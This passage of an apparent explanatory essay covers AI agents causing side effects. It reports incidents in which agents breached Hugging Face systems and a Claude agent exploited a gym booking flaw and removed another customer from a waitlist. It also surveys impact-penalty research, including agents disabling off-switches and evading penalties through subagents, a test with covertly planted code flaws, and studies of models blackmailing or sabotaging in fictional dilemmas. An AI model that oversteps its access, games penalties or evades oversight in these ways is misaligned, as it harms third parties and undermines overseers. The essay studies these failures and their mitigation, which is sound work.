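OpenAI and Hugging Face have stayed on good terms. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, as saying he strongly believes OpenAI had no malicious intent. It adds that the case is likely to raise questions about who is liable when an agent breaches another company's systems.

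### A place in a fitness class

Andrew Bird, who works for an Australian company that sells AI products, wanted a place in a popular pilates class at his gym in Melbourne. According to NDTV, citing a report by the broadcaster ABC, he asked an agent he was testing to get him one. The agent used Anthropic's Claude through a program called OpenClaw. It booked him into a class months earlier than the gym allowed, then removed another person from a waiting list.

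The OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, says that the agent exploited a security flaw in the booking system. But its AI-generated summary gives a different second step, in which the agent cancelled another customer's reservation to move Bird up the waiting list.

If Bird moved up because the other person lost their place, the harm produced the gain, just as the scheduler in the server room gained when other teams' jobs stopped. If he already had the place he wanted, the harm was incidental. A log of his position before and after the removal would show which happened. The agent wasn't in training, so "reward" here has to mean success at the job Bird gave it. Neither account suggests that the agent tampered with any measure of its own performance.

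Responsibility is also unclear. The OECD entry says the agent acted autonomously, but also that someone "used and misused" it. SigmaLive's *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot* quotes a blog post in which Bird wrote that the bot "was not malicious. It was helpful."

The damage was tiny compared with the intrusion at Hugging Face, but the case is in some ways more informative about everyday risk, because a commercial model was doing an ordinary errand and the request didn't call for hacking. If the OECD's version is right, this is also the closest of these cases to an exploited side effect in everyday use.

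### From cases to frequencies

One reliable case is enough to show that such behaviour happens outside games and artificial tests. But like the collected examples of specification gaming, it can't show how common the behaviour is. Bird's story would have been just as newsworthy whether his agent did this once in a hundred bookings or once in ten million.

In the Hugging Face incident, METR says that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were probably no more than 3 or 4 per cent of the total. But of 533 agents that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in. Neither percentage would apply in another setting. The attackers shared discoveries, gave one another assignments and mostly ran on the same model, so for many purposes they are closer to one event than to 700 separate ones.

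Harm is also more likely to appear in case reports if somebody notices it. Alibaba Cloud's firewall happened to detect the mining traffic, and Lemkin could see that his records were gone. At OpenAI, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the agents on 27 June, but the staff on call decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. Other harm is harder to notice. A person who loses a place on a waiting list may never learn why. An agent that gained reward by slowing down jobs running nearby could be even harder to catch, because the only trace might be a warm rack and a few late results.

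## Penalising changes to the environment

If an impact penalty works, it makes premise 5 of the informal argument false, because the penalty applies even to routes to reward that the designer never listed. Researchers developed the main versions between 2018 and 2020 and tested them on simulated agents far simpler than the language-model agents of 2026.

### Reward minus a charge for change

Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals:

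R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ × d(s, b).

Here R_spec is the reward the designer wrote, s is the state the agent has brought about, and b is the baseline state. The *deviation measure*, d, gives the distance between s and b. The weight, λ, sets how many points the agent loses for each unit of deviation.

A suitably weighted penalty permits changes that the task needs and discourages those that only save a little effort. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast breaking a vase on the way across a room with breaking eggs to make an omelette. Suppose the weighted penalty is 5 points per breakage, the shortcut through the vase saves 1 point, and the omelette earns 50. The robot then walks round the vase but still breaks the eggs. A ban on all irreversible actions would also prevent the robot from making the omelette.

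### What to compare the world with

The most obvious baseline is the agent's starting state. This works if nothing else in the environment changes, but most environments change by themselves. Krakovna and colleagues built a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent can reach its goal equally fast whether or not it touches the dish. Once the customer has eaten, the starting state cannot be restored, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish away, a behaviour called *interference*. In the server room, a scheduler with the same baseline might reduce its penalty by stopping other teams' jobs from finishing.

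A second option is to compare the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in both cases, so the agent no longer has a reason to interfere. But when the task is to prevent something, this *inaction baseline* can give the agent a reason to undo its own work, which researchers call *offsetting*. In another grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to end the penalty.

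Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a *stepwise inaction baseline*, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalised once, when it takes the vase off the belt. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase safe and incurs no penalty, so the agent has no reason to put it back.

### Relative reachability

The designer also has to decide how to measure deviation. One simple measure is how hard it would be to get from the current state back to the baseline. Define the *reachability* of state y from state x as

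R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and the maximum is over all policies. Nearby states have a reachability close to 1, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is then 1 minus the reachability of the baseline.

This penalty is already at its maximum after one irreversible change, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. *Relative reachability* corrects this by averaging over every possible state y:

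d(s, b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0),

where |S| is the number of states. Suppose there are 100 states, all reachable from the baseline, and ignore the number of steps. An action that leaves 95 of them reachable costs 0.05, and one that leaves 60 costs 0.4.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the difference in a world where a box blocks the agent's way. Pushing the box down into a corner is quicker, but nobody can get it out again. Pushing it to the right takes slightly longer and leaves it movable. Even the push to the right isn't fully reversible, because an agent that pushes the box back ends up on the other side of it. The simple penalty was therefore at its maximum for both pushes, and the agent chose the corner under every baseline. The table shows what agents did under a version of relative reachability that gives less weight to more distant states.

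| Grid world | No penalty | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a belt | Usually left the dish alone | Took the dish | Left it alone | Left it alone |
| Vase on a belt | Saved the vase | Saved it | Saved it, then put it back | Saved it |
| Box in the way | Pushed it into the corner | Pushed it right | Pushed it right | Pushed it right |

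A version that ignored distance also passed all three tests with the inaction baseline. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so this version did not penalise it, and the agent had no penalty to offset.

For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best on a hidden measure of what the designer really wanted. The results therefore show that a good weight existed in these worlds, but a designer without the hidden measure might not have found it. The method also requires the reachability of every state from every other, which means about a million pairs in a world of 1,000 states.

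### Attainable utility preservation

Alex Turner worked on a related method with Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli. They began from the fact that designers can correct a bad reward function after seeing what it does, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already broken the equipment. Breaking a factory machine makes it harder to achieve every goal that needs the machine, probably including the goal the designers should have specified. An agent that stays able to pursue many other goals may therefore stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has written it down.

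Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions besides its main one. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could expect to collect under auxiliary function i after taking action a in state s. Let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The penalty is

Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

which the 2019 version divides by Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing.

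The auxiliary functions in the tests were meaningless, since each one assigned a random number to every state. The standard agent used 30 of them, but five were enough to prevent the side effect in the box world. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others.

They tested the method in five grid worlds. Besides the box and the vase on a belt, these included a person the agent could bump into, an off-switch it could disable, and a pallet that was moving towards a person and that the agent was supposed to leave alone. The table shows which agents behaved as intended.

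| Agent | Box | Person | Off-switch | Vase on belt | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, counting only losses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
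| Attainable utility, full method | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the full method passed every test, although Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to do so too if it used the same baseline and counted gains as well as losses. The agents with penalties in this table had a perfect model of their small world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that had no model and learned by trial and error disabled the off-switch.

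The off-switch world is the most relevant to exploited side effects, because the agent could reach its goal only by disabling the switch. If it did nothing, it would be shut down and lose the ability to pursue any goal, so disabling the switch increased its abilities compared with doing nothing. The penalty for this is zero if it counts only losses of ability, but large if it counts every change.

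### The overheated rack with a penalty

In a later version, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, average the change over the n auxiliary goals:

R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|.

This version is easy to apply to the invented scheduler, which expects 105 points a day from overheating the rack and 80 from ordinary work. Suppose overheating changes its ability to reach other goals by 9 on average, and ordinary work changes it by 1. If the penalty counts once a day, ordinary work is better when

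80 − λ > 105 − 9λ,

so any weight above 25/8, or about 3.1, removes the incentive to overheat. At a weight of 4, overheating brings 69 points and ordinary work 76. The weight would have to exceed 80 before the agent preferred to do no work at all, so the designer has plenty of room for error.

How often the agent receives the penalty also matters. If it received the same penalties in each of the eight hours under an inaction baseline, the threshold would fall to 25/64, or about 0.4, and the agent would stop working at any weight above 10.

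The penalty gives no protection if none of the auxiliary goals depends on heat or its consequences. Overheating and ordinary work then receive the same penalty, so overheating scores 25 points more than ordinary work at every weight. A weight above 105 would prevent overheating only by making the agent do nothing. Random goals defined over a full description of the room would probably include some that heat affects, but none will be affected if the designer describes the room only as a queue of jobs. Causal influence diagrams have the same weakness.

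The formula penalises gains as well as losses. Overheating can free servers for the agent, which makes it *better* at any goal that needs computing power, so a penalty on losses alone could miss the effect. But Qᵢ is an average over outcomes, so gains and losses can cancel out. Suppose a shutdown of the other teams' jobs would add 10 to the agent's ability to reach some goal, and a hot rack without a shutdown would subtract 10. If the two are equally likely, Qᵢ doesn't change and the penalty for that goal is zero, even though either outcome would change the agent's ability to reach it.

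### A bonus for keeping future tasks possible

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a similar incentive from a simpler idea. Side effects matter because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. The agent therefore receives a bonus for its ability to complete an unknown future task:

bonus = β × D × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s), with Vᵢ(s) = E[γᴺ].

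F(i) is the probability that the next task will be task i, N is the number of steps the agent would need to complete it, and β sets how much future tasks matter. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that. If γ is 0.99, a task ten steps away contributes about 0.90, and a task that needs a vase the agent has broken contributes nothing.

The bonus by itself gives the agent an incentive to interfere, because some future tasks involve the sushi and the agent gains by keeping it from the customer. Krakovna and colleagues remove this incentive by imagining a second agent that starts from the state that doing nothing would have led to. A future task counts only once both agents have completed it, so in a deterministic world its value is γ raised to the larger of their two step counts. If the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, the second agent can never complete a task that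 needs it, and the first gains nothing by saving it. They prove that if there is no other reward in such a world, no policy earns a larger bonus than doing nothing.

The experiments compared this method with a bonus for being able to return to the starting state. Two of the test worlds were puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by shoving boxes against walls. Coins disappear when collected, so an agent that takes one can no longer return to the starting state. Agents with this bonus left as many boxes stuck as agents with no bonus, two in the smaller puzzle and three in the larger.

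With exact calculations, the future-task method with its baseline avoided all side effects and interference in the four worlds small enough to compute. Exact calculation needed too much memory for the larger puzzle. A neural network that estimated the values could handle it, but left an average of 1.04 boxes stuck per episode in that puzzle and 0.53 in the smaller one. This was a large improvement, but the method was less reliable than with exact calculation.

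### SafeLife

Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley presented a harder set of tests in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019). They thought attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply it to large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. An agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disturb a moving pattern just by approaching it. Its reward depends on creating or destroying certain cells. The side-effect score measures how much the agent disturbs green cells, which don't affect the reward.

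SafeLife has billions of possible states, too many for an agent to learn how much reward it could get under random reward functions like those used in the grid worlds. In 2020, Turner and colleagues instead trained a neural network to compress the agent's view into a single number, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared the resulting agent with one trained by the same method without a penalty.

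| Task | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

A cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting value, limited side effects better in the second and third tasks, where little moved by itself. In the fourth task, agents with this penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

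These were good results for 2020, but they were not very stable. In a second set of runs on the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects, compared with 28 per cent earlier. The main comparison tested agents in the same eight environments where they had trained. When agents trained in more environments, side effects tended to increase but stayed below the level without a penalty. Using four or eight auxiliary rewards worked worse than using one, which surprised Turner and colleagues. The penalty affects only what the agent eventually learns to do, so the agent can still cause damage while it is learning.

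The main limitation of these results for exploited side effects is that SafeLife measures harm that the reward ignores, since disturbing a green cell earns the agent nothing. An agent that gains 25 points from the harm itself has a stronger reason to accept the penalty.

### Effects that arrive late

The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but can miss delayed harm. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase will break when it hits the ground even if the agent does nothing at that step. The baseline therefore also includes a broken vase, and the agent receives no penalty for the break.

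The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*. A model predicts what would happen if the agent took the action and then did nothing for several steps, and compares this with doing nothing throughout. Turner and colleagues show why this is needed with a simplified example in which the agent has two steps to disable an off-switch. Without a rollout, the penalty for disabling it at the first step is only 1, because an agent that did nothing now could still disable it at the next step. If the action were compared with actual shutdown, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the value of γ they used. For the scheduler, a rollout would help only if the model included the fact that heat causes other teams' jobs to shut down.

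Even an accurate rollout can give the wrong incentive. In an example from the future-task paper, an agent has to open the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalises the agent for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Comparing the world with how it would be if the agent had done nothing since the start would give it a reason to close the door, but the same baseline makes the agent that rescued a vase from the belt put it back.

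The difference is that saving the vase on the belt is the purpose of the task, while opening the door is only a step towards the goal. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the inaction baseline from the start and rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done, for example at every step while the rescued vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that rewards large enough to prevent offsetting might also outweigh the penalty for real harm. Some tasks have no finished state to reward, and an agent that keeps receiving reward after it finishes has a reason to resist being switched off. Lindner and colleagues considered the problem unsolved in 2021.

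Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so a stepwise baseline would not penalise it for spilling the passenger's coffee, which the crash would have spilt anyway. Similarly, if doing nothing means letting a data centre's fans stop, an agent that runs the cooling would not be penalised for letting the servers overheat. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction as the baseline with a policy that experts know to be safe. The conventional controller is a natural candidate for cooling, but many tasks have no equivalent.

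### Acting through a second agent

The penalties based on reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can do. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* explains how an agent could avoid these penalties by building another agent. In its main example, a robot assembles a second robot and programs it to stay still for two turns. The first robot's abilities don't change during those turns, so it incurs no penalty for building the second. The first robot then does nothing forever, which under a stepwise baseline always has a penalty of zero, whatever the second robot does.

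A scheduler might do something similar by launching a script that keeps starting jobs after the scheduler has stopped. An agent can also exploit the loophole without a second agent. The penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, so the agent can lower it by restricting its own options in a convenient way.

The inaction baseline keeps more control. It limits the first robot's ability to bring about certain outcomes. The second robot can have that ability but can't use it without raising the penalty. Rollouts that assume continued inaction also keep some restrictions in place, since the first robot really is inactive. A designer could try to add the second robot's abilities to the penalty, but would then need a rule for what counts as an agent. A boulder that the robot sets rolling also affects the environment after the robot has stopped, and it makes little sense to ask what the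 boulder could have chosen to do.

These hand-built examples in a grid world show that the loophole exists, but an agent would need considerable foresight to find it. Trial and error would rarely produce a working second robot.

### Choosing the weight

If the weight λ is too low, the penalty doesn't change the agent's behaviour, and if it is too high, the agent stops doing its task. Both happened in the experiments. In the 2019 grid worlds, reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, which removed the agent's ability to pursue any auxiliary goal. The net reward for reaching it was 1 − λ, so agents never reached the goal when λ exceeded 1. In SafeLife, agents with high weights stopped moving.

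Turner and colleagues suggested starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This works for the scheduler with the original numbers. Ordinary work becomes worthwhile when the weight falls to 80, while overheating the rack becomes better than doing nothing only at 105/9, or about 12, so the designer would see useful work first and could stop there. But if overheating changed the agent's other abilities by only 1.2, it would become worthwhile at 87.5, and the designer would see the agent overheat the rack before it did any useful work. Lowering the weight is safe only if the harmful route earns less reward per unit of change than ordinary work does.

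Some environments may have no good weight for the penalty. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic world, small actions have large effects. Walking across a field could eventually change the weather, so an agent that predicts consequences accurately would find that almost everything it does has a huge impact. With most weights it would do nothing, and a weight low enough to let it work might also fail to prevent real damage. Describing the world in less detail helps a little, because it removes many differences. But the penalty still has to distinguish a change in the weather that nobody minds from a hurricane, and it can't do that by measuring only the size of the change, without some information about what people value.

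### A weight that changes after each mistake

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents and no longer requires the designer to choose the penalty's weight, λ. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, including a cautious baseline such as deferring to a person, and gives each a score, U. A group of *overseers*, which can be weaker language models or any other scoring rules, then rates every action. The penalty for an action, Δ, is the absolute difference between an overseer's rating of that action and its rating of the baseline, summed over all overseers. The system takes the action with the highest U − λΔ.

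The designer sets a target, α, for how often the agent may do something unacceptable. After each step, someone or something records a loss, ℓ, which is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise in the simplest case. The weight then changes by

λ(new) = λ(old) + η × (ℓ − α),

where η is the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.3 and a target of 5 per cent, a violation raises the weight by 0.285, and a safe step lowers it by 0.015. One violation therefore cancels out 19 safe steps, so the weight settles where about one step in 20 is a violation.

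Overman and Bayati prove that after T steps, the average loss is at most

α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T,

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline. The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows. The result holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen. It requires that the baseline action never causes a loss and that every other action has a penalty above zero. It also assumes that the system observes each loss accurately and at once.

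λ* is the largest ratio of extra score to extra penalty for any action. If ordinary scheduling is the baseline, and the overseers' ratings of the overheating plan differ from those of the baseline by 8 in total, the ratio is again 25/8. With the settings above and a starting weight of zero, the scheduler would overheat the rack on each of the first 11 days and then, after a brief adjustment, once every 20 days. The rack would overheat on 16 of the first 100 days, just within the theorem's limit of 16.4 per cent.

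The guarantee therefore applies to the rate of harm, and the agent keeps causing harm at that rate whenever doing so increases its reward. This may be acceptable for a hot rack but not for a fire, and Overman and Bayati say their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. If no overseer rates the overheating plan differently from ordinary work, the penalty is zero and the guarantee fails, just as the fixed penalty fails when no auxiliary goal depends on heat.

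The main experiment used 300 programming problems from SWE-bench. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions with different amounts of effort. About half the time, it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each solution, and each copy saw only four randomly chosen files from the project. The least thorough solution was the baseline.

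| Rule for choosing a solution | Hidden flaw accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of accepted flaws stayed close to the target or below it, but at a target of 5 per cent, the system solved only about half as many problems as it did without a penalty. The test was artificial, since the experimenters planted the flaws and could tell the system exactly when it had accepted one. Only the most thorough solution contained a planted flaw, so always choosing the middle one would have avoided them all.

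The method adapted well when the share of sabotaged solutions jumped from 20 to 80 per cent partway through a run. With a target of 5 per cent, it accepted flaws in 6.1 per cent of cases while the share was high. A rival method, in which the reviewers voted and the acceptance threshold changed over time, accepted them in 18.2 per cent.

Overman and Bayati also tried text adventure games that offer rewards for unethical choices. In one game, a target of 10 per cent reduced violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent and lowered the reward by about a tenth. In another, the same target reduced violations from 30 to 8.2 per cent and lowered the reward by about a quarter.

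A grid-world experiment compared the adjustable weight with a fixed one. The agent had to cross a field without harming the animals in it, which were numerous in summer and scarce in winter. The rate of harmful steps was nearly the same with either weight, about 23 per cent, but the agent earned a reward of 70 with the adjustable weight and 62 with the fixed one. In sample runs, the agent did less harm with the adjustable weight in summer (61 against 88) and more in winter (55 against 19). Total harm was slightly higher with the adjustable weight because the loss recorded only whether a step did any harm, not how much.

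All of this depends on somebody noticing the harm. Overman and Bayati show that delays in reporting make little difference in the long run, and that random errors tend to average out. Errors that all point the same way persist. If the room's monitors missed half of the overheated days, the system would treat those days as safe and lower the weight after each one. The recorded rate would settle at the 5 per cent target, but the rack would overheat on about one day in ten.

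## Inferring what people would object to

An impact penalty measures how much an agent changes its environment, whether or not anyone minds. Alternatively, the agent could work out which effects matter to people and avoid only those. Such an agent would break eggs to make an omelette but walk round the vase, and the designer wouldn't have to find a penalty weight that allows breaking the eggs but prevents breaking the vase.

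Between 2017 and 2019, researchers tried this in small simulated worlds, using explicit calculations about what people want. Developers of language-model agents now rely mostly on what a model has learned from text and training, and on written principles and instructions.

### The stated reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) treats a reward function as evidence of what the designer wants rather than a definition of it. A designer writes a reward with certain situations in mind and checks that it works in those, so it provides little evidence of what she wants in situations she didn't consider.

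In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She expects only dirt and grass, but the robot later meets lava. It can handle this in four steps:

1. It takes the reward Alice wrote, together with the environment she had in mind when she wrote it.
2. It considers many candidate rewards that she might really have intended.
3. It makes a candidate more probable if the behaviour that Alice's written reward produces in that environment would be good by the candidate's standard.
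4. In the new environment, it picks a plan that holds up even under the least favourable of the plausible candidates.

The third step uses a simple model of a fallible designer. If the intended reward is w, the probability that she writes a particular reward is proportional to

exp(β × V),

where V is the amount of w the robot would earn, on average, by following the written reward in the environment she imagined. The number β sets how good the robot takes her to be at writing rewards. Working backwards to a probability for w also means comparing her choice with all the other rewards she could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate. One of their shortcuts treats the written reward as if Alice had demonstrated the right behaviour β times.

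An example with invented numbers shows why the last step matters. Alice gives 10 points for the target, subtracts 1 for each square of dirt, and doesn't mention lava, so lava counts as zero. The short route crosses three squares of dirt and two of lava. The long route crosses nine squares of dirt. The environment Alice imagined had no lava, so if candidates that differ only in their value for lava start out equally probable, they stay equally probable.

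| Value of a lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as written) | 7 | 1 |
| −20 | −33 | 1 |
| +20 | 47 | 1 |
| Average of the three | 7 | 1 |
| Worst of the three | −33 | 1 |

A robot that took the reward literally would drive through the lava. So would one that averaged over the candidates, because the average is the written reward again. Only the cautious robot goes round. (Caution of this kind can depend on where the robot sets zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points, and the average of what the robot would meet in training worked best.)

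They tested the method in a grid world named Lavaland. The training maps contained only dirt and grass, while lava covered 5 per cent of the test maps. When the robot had a separate indicator for each terrain, it avoided lava reliably. In another version, it had two sensors that always agreed in training, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The training maps couldn't show which sensor Alice meant to rely on, so the cautious robot headed for a target that both sensors recognised.

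The harder versions had no lava indicator. Each square gave off 50 numbers that depended on its terrain, and the designer fitted a reward to samples of the three familiar kinds (dirt, grass and target). The robot still did well, because rewards that would implicitly punish lava fitted the evidence as well as the reward she wrote. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted every square into one of the three kinds, because some lava squares then looked like the target before the inference began.

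The method makes the robot cautious about everything new, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold, and they expected the real remedy to be asking the designer follow-up questions. The candidate reward functions must also be able to express the objection. If the robot had perceived the terrain only as red, green and blue colour values, probably no weighted sum of those three numbers would have come close to what Alice wanted.

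### What people have already taken care of

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, looked to the environment for information about what people would object to. People have usually lived or worked in a place before a robot arrives, so the condition of the place partly reflects what they want. An intact vase in the middle of a busy room suggests that people have been walking around it.

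The method works backwards from the present state. For each candidate reward, it assumes a person has been acting more or less in line with that reward, and adds up the probability of every past that could have led to the present state. Suppose Alice has crossed the room five times, and there are two equally short paths across it, one of them through the vase. The vase would have had a 1/32 chance of surviving, or about 3 per cent, if she didn't care about it, and would almost certainly have survived if she did. A robot that began with even odds should now be about 97 per cent sure that she cares.

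If the vase is in a far corner, the same calculation gives no evidence about whether Alice cares about it, because it would be intact either way. The odds stay even. Shah and colleagues included a case like this among their test worlds, and the method correctly learned nothing from it.

It could also learn what people want *done*, which no impact penalty can. In one test world, a person had been gathering apples into a basket, and the robot inferred that apples belong there. But the method needs a good model of how the environment works and some idea of how long people have been acting in it, and the test worlds were tiny. It can also mistake neglect for preference, for example by inferring that someone likes a dusty shelf when they have just been too busy to clean it.

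### Asking before changing anything

If an agent can't infer whether a change is acceptable, it can ask the user. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the environment as a list of features, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. The user has marked some features as free to change and others as off limits. The agent treats every feature the user hasn't marked as off limits until the user says otherwise.

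An agent that asked about every feature would annoy the user, so the method considers only features that some useful plan would change. It then picks the question with the smallest worst-case *regret*, which is the gap between the reward the agent gets and the reward it could have gotten if it had known all the user's wishes.

For example, a delivery robot can earn 8 points by crossing a carpet and dirtying it, 6 by leaving a door open, or 2 by taking a longer route that changes nothing. It may ask the user one question. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user says no but wouldn't have minded the door. The robot then earns 2 instead of 6, a regret of 4. If it asks about the door, the worst case is that the user says no but wouldn't have minded the carpet, and the robot earns 2 instead of 8, a regret of 6. It should therefore ask about the carpet, because the worst-case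 regret is smaller.

Asking is safer than guessing, as long as the agent can foresee which features its plan will change and the list of features is complete, since the agent can't ask about a feature that isn't on the list.

### Learned judgement and written principles

A language model starts with far more information about what people dislike than any of these robots had. Its training text includes many complaints about broken vases, deleted files and overheated machines, so it seldom has to infer these objections from scratch. But the model may not act on this information, and instructions alone don't guarantee that it will. A strict prompt almost eliminated cheating in one set of programming tests but barely reduced it in another.

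Developers therefore also train models on how to behave. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this at Anthropic. The main tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could protect itself or its goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took an action of this kind in 22 per cent of runs. The table shows the rate after further training on different material, with the amount of material given in tokens, the word fragments that models process.

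| Extra training material | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which an AI declines to do harm | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with better reasoning about ethics | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

The result in the second row is surprising because every example showed the right choice in a situation much like the test. Adding good reasons helped far more than adding examples of good conduct. The advice in the last row came from ordinary chats in which the *user* was tempted to break a rule or evade oversight, which is very different from an AI acting on its own. Claude wrote the answers and then rewrote them to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour stayed at 19 per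 cent.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Together, these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent in one experiment, although few if any of the stories involved blackmail. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. Part of their explanation is that a model without relevant safety training falls back on what it learned from fiction about AIs. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

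Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score but did not make the model better behaved in general, according to a broader automated audit. Training on the small set of advice gave the best result on the audit's overall measure of misbehaviour. A developer who trained on the test and then relied on its score would have lost a warning of misbehaviour while barely improving the model's behaviour.

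These results have two limits that matter for side effects. First, Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training environments that encourage it. An agent would learn to exploit a side effect through that kind of training. Second, the test scenarios make the harmful option obvious. A model that declines to blackmail an engineer has judged that option correctly, but it didn't have to discover that an innocent-looking action would hurt someone.

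Better training has not removed AI models' willingness to do harm in order to complete a task. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), this willingness contributed to incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests run without their usual cyber safeguards.

Lindsey, who also works at Anthropic, on the team that studies what happens inside models, is less hopeful than Kutasov and colleagues. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly. Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

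The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues found the same weakness in the most obvious kind of training. Their better methods provide evidence that wide transfer is possible, but that evidence comes mainly from a few families of tests. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement from experience, so it is harder to check, but it came seven months later. It seems safest to expect good conduct to carry over to a new kind of situation only once someone has tested it there. Those tests may become harder to interpret. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so someone who reads that reasoning may miss more.

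### When a hazard is nobody's job

An agent's good conduct may not carry over to some situations, such as working in a team. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that teams of agents could behave less ethically than a single agent running on the same model. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

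In one of their tasks, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less, but it couldn't do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose which requirement to give up, and according to the instructions, a missed case would be fatal.

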